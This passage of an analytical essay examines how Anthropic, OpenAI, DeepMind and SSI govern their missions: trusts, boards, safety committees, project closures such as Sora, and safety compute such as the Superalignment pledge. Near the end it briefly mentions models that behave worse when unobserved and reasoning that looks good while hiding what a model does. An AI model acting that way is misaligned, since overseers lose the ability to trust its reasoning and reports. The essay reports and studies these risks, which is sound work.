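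2. **The trustees turn to the board.** The four directors they elected are not their delegates. Each must balance the three interests and may conclude that the trustees are wrong. If all four vote to stop the release, they win by four to three. If one of them sides with the managers, the release goes ahead by the same margin.
3. **The trustees replace a director.** They can remove one of their four who voted for the release and elect someone more cautious. This takes time, because they have to find a qualified person willing to join a board in the middle of a fight. Meanwhile the managers may launch. Anthropic could later withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it couldn't take back what users had already learned from it.
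4. **The new majority gives an order.** The board can tell the managers to stop, and can dismiss the chief executive if he refuses. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them here, because that share has no say over the trust's four seats.
5. **The founders try to overrule the trust.** On Mowshowitz's reading they need the employees. They also need to agree among themselves. If they don't, their share follows the public stockholders, who would gain influence at the moment the founders were most divided.
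6. **An investor sues over the lost revenue.** Anyone with $2 million of stock could try. The suit would probably fail if the directors had taken advice, recorded their reasons and had no personal conflict.

An empty seat would change the second step, because the trust is entitled to a majority of the authorised seats but has a majority of the votes only if it keeps them filled. When loops described the board in early October, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. That left three trust directors and three others. If they had split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have decided the dispute himself by breaking the tie.

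Early warning would help the trustees. They already receive advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives them time to act through their directors. Outsiders can watch how long the trust leaves seats empty and whether it ever removes a director. A trust that took six months to fill a seat would struggle to stop a release due next week.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

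OpenAI's enforcers have more direct powers, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on them. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit into a large stockholder with no control over the business, apparently in part because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a conventional company with no cap on profits. But both attorneys general had to approve any such change, and OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with them. It kept the nonprofit in control and removed the profit cap.

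Under the structure in force since October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company, with a warrant for more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. As well as its veto over changes to the mission, it has one over certain major transactions. The attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring on several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove any of them.
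- On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission.
- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can demand safeguards and halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

The other stockholders' one check on the Foundation is that holders of two-thirds of the votes outside it can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite" because the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements.

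In the hypothetical dispute, OpenAI's committee could order the company to hold the model back without first finding new directors. Normally an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can then step in, and its authority could be broad, since many AI projects raise some question of safety or security.

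The weak point in enforcing a mission is who holds the power to do it. When OpenAI restructured, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the Anthropic trust's original trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

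OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This defence has some merit, since two hostile boards could paralyse a company, and Foundation directors who never saw the business from inside would know less about what to stop. But directors who sit on both boards must weigh profit in one meeting and ignore it in another. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

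Profits can have this effect even if the directors don't personally receive them. The Foundation's stake funds its charitable work, so a director who votes to halt a lucrative release shrinks a budget that he or she helps to spend. The director could sincerely regard that as a loss for humanity. This is the earlier argument that money serves the mission, and here the people making it would also be responsible for enforcing the mission.

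The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation appoints, or fails to remove, directors who act against the mission, or if the safety committee neglects its job. Fried and Reiter doubt that state officials will have the will, the means or the political weight to do this well. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify these terms should its structure make a stock market listing difficult.

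Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the committee is working, though some groups have tried to grade OpenAI's compliance with the conditions. If the committee never halts a release, either the releases were all safe enough or the committee was unwilling to act. OpenAI could show which by publishing how often the committee asked for changes and what happened to each request.

### Google DeepMind's missing enforcer

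Google DeepMind has no trust, foundation or special committee with legal power to hold it to its mission. It answers to Alphabet, whose directors owe the ordinary duty to stockholders. Hassabis can argue for holding back a product, and Alphabet may well listen, but he would have to persuade it that caution is profitable in the long run or that the lost profit is small enough to accept. A public promise is also weak if no one can enforce it. Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News notes that the words were not legally binding.

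DeepMind's leaders wanted something stronger and spent years seeking more autonomy from Google, which had bought the lab in 2014, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. One idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google would not agree, and in spring 2021 Hassabis told staff the talks were over.

The timing probably hurt DeepMind's founders. Founders have the most bargaining power before they sell, when the buyer still needs their consent. After the sale, DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing power and had little to offer in return for independence.

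DeepMind has the weakest formal protection of the three labs, because nobody would have the job of objecting if Alphabet chose not to show restraint. That doesn't prove DeepMind behaves worst. Alphabet's other businesses give it the money to be patient, and a parent company can choose restraint without a legal duty to do so.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director on 17 November 2023, using the strongest power a board has. At the time, the nonprofit's directors fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary, whose investors had all been warned to treat their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

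The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, learned of the decision minutes before the announcement. It publicly affirmed its support for OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board’s mission".

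That was a defensible reading of the mission. If a company is about to harm humanity, a board that serves humanity should be willing to close it. But closing OpenAI would have achieved little, because Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although as a director he had helped to remove Altman three days earlier.

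On 22 November the board announced that Altman would return. Every director except Adam D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Altman's firing was a poor test of whether a board will enforce a safety mission, because safety may not have been the main issue. Fried and Reiter say the board was apparently motivated at least in part by concern that Altman was commercialising products too quickly. But an independent review, cited by Stokel-Walker, found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety.

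It was a much better test of whether legal control amounts to real control. The board had every formal power it needed and still lost in five days. A lab's value lies largely in people who can resign and in computing power that a partner supplies. If a rich company is willing to hire the staff, they can defeat a board without winning a vote. Employees paid partly in shares also have a financial reason to oppose the board.

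The current safety committee's power might hold up better because it is narrower. Few employees will leave a company because one model ships late, but many will leave if the board removes a leader they trust. A committee that repeatedly blocked an important product might still set off the same revolt.

### Musk's lawsuit

In principle, a court can also enforce a mission. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a founding agreement. He dropped that case in June and filed a similar one in August.

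The second case reached trial, where former directors testified that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk because he had brought his claims too late. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and this case can't settle it unless an appeal revives the claims. Neither side can fairly cite the verdict or the testimony as a finding on that question.

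Musk was an awkward enforcer because his own AI company competes with OpenAI and would have benefited if he had won. The attorneys general had no such interest, and they got results sooner. A year before the jury reached its verdict, they preserved the nonprofit's control by withholding their consent until OpenAI changed its plan. Withholding consent gives an enforcer more leverage than a lawsuit does when the lab needs that consent to raise money.

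### The case against mission guardians

Most critics of these structures worry that the people guarding a mission will do too little, because investors, founders and employees will pressure them into giving way. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, and they draw their main evidence from the ice cream industry.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For two decades the two sides settled their conflicts privately. In July 2021 the directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected, but it couldn't easily remove the directors. Several American states sold Unilever securities in protest, and lawsuits followed. Gioino reports that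 Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the following months.

The directors didn't get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. The new owner then imposed term limits that removed three of the independent directors, and the rest resigned.

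Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble": the guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and several of the people most concerned about safety left. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. A mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so nobody can measure success well enough to reward guardians for it.
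2. Investors can't remove the guardians, and the intended beneficiaries can't either.
3. Guardians therefore face few consequences for a bad decision, whether it harms investors, the mission or both.

The first two steps are sound. The evidence for the conclusion is thinner, because Fried and Reiter know of only three firms with guardians whose missions clash sharply with investors' interests. They exclude Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities want the companies to make money. Anthropic's guardians have also not yet faced an open conflict. Other things move a share price over several months too, so the ice cream dispute can't account for all of Unilever's loss. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes he discusses.

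Another possible explanation for both failures is that the guardians had too little power to win the fights they started. Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever kept control of the company's finances and operations and could work around them. OpenAI's directors lost because the staff could leave. The guardians' weakness is as much a reason to give them stronger or better-chosen powers as to do without them. But stronger guardians could also do more harm to investors, who might then refuse to fund the lab.

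Fried prefers Anthropic's approach because investors could dismiss guardians who went too far. He and Reiter don't expect investors to use that power when humanity really is in danger, but people rarely agree on whether it is. In the invented dispute, the trustees feared a biological weapon, while the managers considered the tests inconclusive. Investors losing $2 billion a month would have a strong reason to side with the managers. The October prospectus also weakens Fried's case for Anthropic's approach. If the founders and employees now hold the power to dismiss guardians, it protects investors only when those insiders agree with them.

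The best argument for guardians is that most people a lab might harm own none of its shares. Directors chosen by investors will tend to consider those people's losses only when the losses threaten profits. Governments could protect these people instead, but Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this quickly. They also accept that in-house guardians could benefit society.

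Their more worrying objection is that if guardians make one lab give up a profitable but dangerous product, a lab without guardians may sell it, and the public gains little. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, adopted such a structure when they left to start rival companies. This suggests that guardians won't spread by themselves. The competition objection is strongest when rivals are close behind with the same product, and weaker when the lab is ahead or the danger is specific to its own model.

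A lab could also limit the damage of a mistake by its trustees by letting them delay any release by sixty days, once per model, if they published their reasons. In the invented dispute, this would cost Anthropic about $4 billion. Investors could estimate the cost in advance, and staff would have less reason to revolt than if the trustees dismissed the chief executive. Managers would have two months to run better tests. If the results were still inconclusive, the trustees would have to allow the release or use their more drastic power to replace directors.

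## Choosing products and ending side projects

Trustees and directors review only a few of a lab's decisions. Managers make the rest, mostly by dividing engineers and chips among teams. A lab could hold back a dangerous model on its board's orders and still choose all its other projects based on expected revenue.

If a lab wants its mission to reach these smaller decisions, it can put every project through four steps:

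1. Before work starts, the team writes down how the project will serve the mission, in a form that could prove false.
2. Managers set a review date and state the result they expect by then.
3. At the review, they compare the project with the best other use of the same people and chips.
4. They end the project if it loses.

Suppose a lab assigns twenty engineers and 2,000 chips to an AI maths tutor for schools in poor countries. The team predicts that within six months, pupils who use it will learn fractions in half the usual time. At the review, the pupils need three-quarters of the usual time, and the tutor brings in no revenue. The same engineers and chips could improve the lab's coding tool and bring in another $150 million a year.

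If the managers compare only revenue, the tutor was bound to lose before any pupil used it. If they judge by the mission, they have to name work that the $150 million would pay for and the lab can't otherwise afford, such as a study of whether its models deceive their users. If they can't name any, they should keep the tutor, even though it missed its target.

Each step can go wrong. A team can write a claim so loose that no result would refute it, such as "advances beneficial AI". Managers can postpone the review of a project they like. The comparison is probably the hardest step to get right, because the coding tool comes with a revenue forecast and the pupils' learning doesn't, and managers usually favor the option with a number. Outsiders won't see the memos, but they can notice if a lab doesn't explain a project's purpose until the day it closes the project, or if every project it closes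 was losing money.

### How Anthropic's product teams choose

Anthropic has a group called Labs that tries out new products. Krieger (2026) describes its method in *How Anthropic Builds*. He co-founded Instagram and spent two years as Anthropic's chief product officer before moving to a more hands-on role.

Labs reviews every project every two weeks and decides whether to continue it, change its direction or close it. Krieger says Labs has closed projects in basically every cycle. It can do this because each project has only a temporary team. The project's leader usually doesn't manage the other team members, so they keep the same manager when the project ends. Claude Design began with a temporary team, and Anthropic hired people specifically for it only after it had shipped, gained users and received a second release in June.

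Ending a project is still unpleasant. Krieger had worked hard on one project, and he opened a meeting about closing it by telling colleagues how sad and frustrated he was. Ending a product is harder after launch, when people depend on it. Anthropic staff discuss which features to remove in a Slack channel called Project Unship, but low use alone isn't enough to decide. Krieger remembers Instagram features that only 4% to 5% of users touched, but if twenty such features each had a different 5%, together they could matter to everybody.

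Labs reviews its projects regularly and is willing to end them, but Krieger's account doesn't include a test of whether a project serves the mission. Claude Design got a permanent team because it attracted users, and a startup that cared only about growth would have kept it for the same reason. Reviewing projects every two weeks also favours work that becomes popular quickly. A tool that helped governments check labs' safety claims might need a year to find its first ten users, and by then it would have looked like a failure at about two dozen reviews.

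Cat Wu, head of product for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, says the time needed for many features has fallen from six months to one month, and sometimes to a day, according to an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else*. She credits clear goals and a light release process, in which Anthropic labels almost everything a "research preview" that it might not support forever. Her team also publishes principles that let anyone make decisions without asking. Wu gave openly commercial reasons for at least one product choice, saying that Anthropic restricted the use of its subscriptions through an outside tool because computing power was too scarce to subsidise other companies' products, and it put its own first.

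### Constraint or coordination?

Anthropic's rule "Put the mission first", which the company calls the final arbiter of its decisions, could settle disputes between teams. Suppose the Claude Code team and a team building safeguards want the same ten engineers. Under the rule, each team has to argue that its use of the engineers would do more for the mission, not just that it needs them to meet its own targets. The losing team gives way even if it then misses its goals for the quarter.

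Some testimony suggests that this works. Meyer's *Mission as Management* quotes Daniel Freeman, a former Google employee now at Anthropic, who says competitors have fiefs that are "low-key at war with each other" and that he has "absolutely never felt that at Anthropic". But he is one employee praising his current employer, and Wu credits her team's speed to goals and process. Still, people who share a purpose plausibly waste less time defending territory.

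Quick agreement shows that a mission helps teams coordinate, but not that it constrains their decisions. Evidence of constraint comes from which teams win disputes. Suppose teams at a lab argue over chips twenty times in a year. If the team that would earn more wins every time, the mission may have made the arguments shorter and friendlier, but it changed none of the outcomes. If that team loses six, and the written reasons for those six concern the mission, then the mission probably decided them.

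Labs don't publish records like this. The best candidate at Anthropic is still its account of holding back the first Claude in 2022, when it had far less revenue to protect. In their talks, Krieger and Wu describe a company that is very good at building and dropping products quickly, but they don't mention any product that Anthropic dropped for not serving the mission even though it would have made money.

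### OpenAI's "side quests"

In 2025, OpenAI launched a video app, a web browser and a shopping checkout, announced a jobs platform, and began a hardware project with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Evans (2026) sees these projects as a search for "something more durable than a commodity model". If several labs sell models of about the same quality, each needs to give customers another reason to stay. If Evans is right, most of the side projects were commercial bets from the start, so OpenAI was not shifting its priorities from its mission to revenue when it closed them.

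Competition then forced OpenAI to choose among its projects. In early December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared an internal "code red". OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told guests at a Fortune conference that the code red would force the company to focus (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026, OpenAI's main worry was Anthropic, whose coding tools were winning over businesses.

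That month Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff at a meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only*. She added that OpenAI had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses. *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) reports that she also called Anthropic's growing popularity a "wake-up call" and blamed fragmentation for slowing OpenAI down and making its quality targets harder to hit.

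#### Sora and the Disney deal

Sora turned written prompts into short videos. OpenAI first showed the model in February 2024 and released it as an app in September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at about a million and soon fell to less than half that, while Sora lost roughly $1 million a day.

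OpenAI announced the closure of Sora on 24 March 2026, in a post that Fortune's *AI plot twist* (2026) describes as four sentences with few details. Three months earlier, Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. That deal collapsed before any money changed hands. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* cites reports that Disney's team learned of the closure half an hour after meeting with OpenAI about a joint project.

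OpenAI's spokesperson gave this reason: "As we focus and compute demand grows". Sora's researchers would turn to world simulation, building models of how physical objects behave, to advance robotics that "will help people solve real-world, physical tasks".

Tangermann's *Slopped Out* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that neither Sora's bills nor its copyright problems drove the decision. OpenAI reportedly wanted chips for coding and business products based on its next model, code-named Spud, and had moved Sora's chips to Spud before the announcement. It also rejected the Sora team's proposal for a new video model inside ChatGPT because training one would cost too much.

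Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* puts more weight on a possible stock market listing. Closing Sora removed a source of copyright claims and deepfake complaints before new investors arrived, which could have been a welcome side effect even if the Journal is right about the main reason.

The size of the sums is further evidence that chips mattered more than cash. A loss of $1 million a day comes to about $365 million a year, less than 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Disney's $1 billion would have covered about eight days of that cash burn. OpenAI could absorb losses of that size, but it couldn't easily buy more chips, because every frontier lab was short of them.

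The spokesperson's statement and the press reports are compatible, because the researchers went to robotics and the chips went to coding. But the spokesperson described how the researchers will help people and didn't mention that the chips will help OpenAI sell software to companies.

#### The adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. He defended this on principle, saying that OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults" and was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

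OpenAI delayed the feature twice. In the week Sora closed, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reported that OpenAI confirmed the hold and gave the same reason as for Sora, a need to refocus.

Other accounts, based on Financial Times reporting, describe a fight over the harm the mode could do. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had already opposed it unanimously, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The age-checking system also mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts the number of under-age users at 100 million a week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them. heise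 online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance from staff were decisive, because the risk was too great and the mode would have added little to OpenAI's business.

OpenAI reportedly wanted to wait for long-term research before going ahead with ChatGPT's adult-content mode, but did not cancel it outright. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

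Of everything OpenAI stopped that spring, dropping the adult mode looks most like a decision made for the mission, because people inside the company objected to the harm it might do. But OpenAI had kept the plan despite its advisers' unanimous opposition, and a purely commercial lab would also have dropped a feature that carried a large risk and earned little. The merits of Altman's principle had not changed between October and March, so if that principle was OpenAI's real reason for building the mode, "refocusing" was a poor reason to give it up.

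#### Shopping, science and what OpenAI kept

Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, let people buy goods from Walmart, Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI dropped it after six months because handling the transactions proved harder than expected, but kept the part that helps people find and compare products.

In April, OpenAI split up OpenAI for Science, a unit led by its former product chief, Kevin Weil, and spread its work across other research teams. Weil and Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, both announced their departures on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* reports that OpenAI also closed Prism, a web app for scientists launched in January, and moved its team of about ten to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said it wanted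 to bring scientific work closer to its core model, product and infrastructure teams, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Leaders Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles Leave as Company Narrows Focus*.

However, OpenAI kept many other projects. Rumage's mid-April inventory still includes robotics, a health service that reads users' medical records, the jobs platform, and the devices planned with Ive, which about 200 engineers were working on. Court filings show that the first device won't ship before February 2027. OpenAI also planned to merge its browser, Atlas, with ChatGPT and Codex in a single desktop app, and it continued to test advertising.

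OpenAI also took on new projects. On 2 April, within about three weeks of her speech on side quests, Simo announced that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a technology talk show that streams three hours a day. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) describes another new venture, reportedly valued at $10 billion, to distribute OpenAI's technology. Labs often make such deals with private equity firms, hoping that the companies those firms own will become large customers.

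### Testing three explanations

OpenAI might have decided which projects to close based on its mission, near-term revenue or how many chips each project used. These explanations overlap, but they predict different decisions for some projects.

| Project | If the mission decided | If near-term revenue decided | If the chip shortage decided | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Close the app unless it brings broad benefits. Keep any research that helps build AGI. | Close it, because it loses money and users. | Close it early, because video needs far more computing than text. | Closed the app and moved its researchers to world simulation for robotics |
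| Science team | Keep it and perhaps enlarge it, because discoveries can benefit nearly everyone. | Shrink it or attach it to a product that sells. | Limit its heaviest computing. Leave a small app like Prism alone. | Spread the team across other groups, closed Prism and moved Prism's staff to Codex |
| Robotics | Keep it if useful robots are part of AGI's benefits. | Cut it, because large sales are probably years away. | Postpone large training runs. Continue cheaper work, such as collecting data. | Kept it and directed Sora's researchers towards it |

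The closure of Sora, the most famous of the closures, is the least useful for judging OpenAI's motives because all three explanations predict that OpenAI would close the app.

The science team is a more informative case. A chip shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI would close an app run by ten people, but a wish to concentrate on products that sell explains it well. This counts against the mission explanation without refuting it, because scientists who sit next to the people training the main models might achieve more than they did in a separate unit. A comparison of how many people and chips OpenAI gave to scientific work before the split and a year later would test this. If both went up, the spokesperson's explanation was probably honest, but it wasn't if the scientists now mostly write features for Codex.

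OpenAI's robotics work suggests that near-term revenue does not decide all of its projects. In early 2026 it had about 100 people teaching a robotic arm to fold laundry and put bread in a toaster, which no customer was paying for. A mission to benefit humanity could justify this work, but so could a plan to sell household robots in the 2030s, and a competent commercial lab plans that far ahead.

The chip shortage explains why OpenAI had to give something up in March, but not why it chose coding over video, since coding agents also use a great many chips. Simo told her staff the reason was business customers. My best reading of the three projects together is that OpenAI gives scarce chips to whatever sells now and keeps a few research projects that might prove valuable later, though Sora alone would be too little evidence for this.

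A better defence of OpenAI than the spokesperson's is that the Charter measures AGI by economically valuable work, so an agent that can do more of the work companies pay for is almost by definition progress towards AGI. Heath (2026), who interviewed the leaders of Codex in the week Sora closed, attributes the shift to a realisation that coding agents are becoming useful for much more than coding. If agents are becoming that widely useful, "nail productivity" was a description of OpenAI's mission.

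This argument works for the first half of OpenAI's mission, building AGI, but leaves out the second half, benefiting everyone. It also makes the mission useless for choosing between projects, because if whatever companies will pay for counts as progress, ranking projects by the mission will usually give the same list as ranking them by revenue.

### OpenAI's first robotics team

OpenAI had closed projects before it had much revenue. In its early years, its researchers built a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. The company shut the robotics division soon afterwards and did not start hiring for a new one until January 2025.

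The earlier closure came before ChatGPT, so OpenAI wasn't giving up robotics to protect a popular product. Research labs often drop promising work for something that looks more promising, and a lab with a binding mission should too. Closing a project that people love is therefore not in itself a sign of mission drift. The restart also shows that a lab can return to a project it has ended, which is a reason to end projects sooner. Restarting takes time and the lab loses some expertise, but in the meantime it can use the people and chips elsewhere.

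The two episodes differ in the best other use of the resources. In the early years, the robotics researchers competed for resources mainly with other research. Sora competed with products that already brought in money from businesses and whose growth OpenAI had promised to investors. A lab that asks the same question in both cases will reach different answers as its commitments grow, even if nobody there has changed their mind about the mission.

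### A lab with no products

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) tries to avoid this problem by having no products to sell. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after he left OpenAI. The company announced, "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap" (Hetzner, 2024). Sutskever said he would not build products on the way to superintelligence, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. The founders argued that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

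SSI has kept the promise so far. As of 25 November 2026 it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). In August an investor predicted that SSI was about to launch a model, but it did not. FutureSearch gives SSI a 3% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and a 40% chance of doing neither through 2028.

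SSI's plan has softened. In November 2025 Sutskever said that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release", in an interview quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. Releasing a system gradually, so that people can find its faults before it becomes more powerful, is a reasonable safety policy, but every other lab describes selling its models the same way. In its July 2026 announcement with NVIDIA (2026), SSI still promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", so it could release early versions of that product and say it had never changed course.

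SSI has no customers, but it still answers to investors. It has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, which also supplies its chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. In 2025 he reportedly turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company, and Gross left for Meta soon afterwards.

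The policy also leaves SSI with less money for research. SSI has raised less in total than Anthropic spent on developing future models in the first half of 2026. Nvidia says the new partnership will increase SSI's computing power tenfold, but Anthropic can pay for much of its research out of sales and SSI can't. If Anthropic is right that safety research needs frontier models, SSI may have made its mission harder to carry out by protecting it from customer pressure. But Sutskever gave up very little if he has found a cheaper route to powerful AI.

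It's too early to say that the policy has required a real sacrifice, because a lab with nothing to sell gives up little by promising not to sell. The promise would be harder to keep if SSI had a model that businesses would pay $10 billion a year for, rivals were getting ahead, and the investors' money was running out. Because SSI is secretive, outsiders also can't tell whether it is patiently making a system safe or is simply behind.

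### When "focus" means revenue

A lab that focuses on its mission and a lab that focuses on its best customers will both close projects, and both will say they are concentrating on what matters. Some signs help to tell them apart, and OpenAI showed several of them in the spring of 2026:

- **Leaders define the main work by who pays for it.** Simo asked staff to get productivity right for businesses. A focus on the mission would name a result for the people who are supposed to benefit.
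- **The exceptions help with selling or publicity.** OpenAI had no time for side quests but bought a talk show, and Simo said she wanted to use its staff's talent for communications and marketing. The show may help people understand AI, as she also hoped, but it won't improve a coding agent.
- **Work without revenue survives by joining a product that has some.** Prism's team went to Codex. This can be good for the work, but the team's next review will probably ask what it did for Codex.
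- **The official reason leaves out the harm.** OpenAI's advisers had warned that the adult mode could hurt people, and the company publicly cited refocusing. If harm had decided the matter, saying so would have cost OpenAI little and would have set a precedent for the next risky feature.
- **Leaders' time moves towards money.** At the meeting where staff learned of Sora's closure, Altman reportedly handed oversight of safety and security to other executives so that he could concentrate on raising capital and securing data centres. Those executives may well do the job better, but the change does show what OpenAI thought most needed its chief executive.

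Anthropic also shows the first of these signs when it keeps Labs projects that gain users and reserves scarce computing power for its own products. It has had fewer embarrassing closures partly because it closes projects before the public hears of them. Labs can end a two-week experiment without disappointing a million users or a partner like Disney, but outsiders can't question the purpose of an experiment they never heard of.

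A lab could make its choices easier to judge by publishing a short note whenever it closes a public product. The note would state how the lab originally said the product served the mission, what resulted, and what the staff and chips will do next. For Sora, OpenAI would have had to write that the chips were going to coding and business products, and give a reason, possibly a good one, why that was better for humanity than video.

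## Dividing staff and computing power between safety and capability research

When OpenAI closed Sora, it moved the chips to models it could sell to businesses. Capability and safety research also compete for a lab's chips. Capability research is meant to make models able to do more, and safety research to make them behave as intended and to find or reduce the harm they can do. New capabilities usually end up in products, while many safety projects never earn anything, so a lab that allocated chips by expected revenue would leave most of its safety researchers with very few.

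### Where the safety researchers sit

Suppose a researcher wants 500 chips for six months to test whether her lab's models behave worse when nothing suggests that people are watching. Whether she gets them depends partly on where she works.

If a safety researcher belongs to a separate team with its own budget, the head of that team can approve her study without asking anyone else. The team can also take on long projects that won't lead to a product, and outsiders can ask whether it received what the lab promised. But whoever controls the lab's chips can still refuse to let the team use them. A separate team may also learn about new models late, and engineers elsewhere in the lab may come to see safety as somebody else's job.

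A safety researcher who works inside the team that trains the model can catch problems while they are easy to fix. OpenAI described one such problem for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies. OpenAI had accidentally graded some released models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is risky because a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it is doing. OpenAI corrected the training rewards and found no clear evidence of damage. Such repairs need people who know the training system well. But an embedded researcher's manager may have a launch in three weeks and want her to work on that first. Her six-month study is then delayed even though nobody decided against it, and outsiders can't see the loss because she never had her own budget.

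The lab could also make capability work wait for her results. The capability researchers would then find her the 500 chips, because they couldn't start their next training run until she finished. But they would also press her to cut the study to two weeks and interpret the results generously. Such a rule also works only at the stages it covers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had deployed a model widely among its own staff before outside testers finished their safety tests. A rule that covered only public release would have allowed this.

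### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the main test of reserving a budget for safety research. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to solve the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than humans, which means getting them to do what people intend. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the work. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the alignment problem over four years.

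The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the Superalignment team, who said it never got close to the promised share. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas.

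Leike gave similar reasons for leaving. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in public. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep rising to "match the stakes of each new model". They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They made a reasonable case for working on the models a lab is building now, but they didn't explain what happened to the chips.

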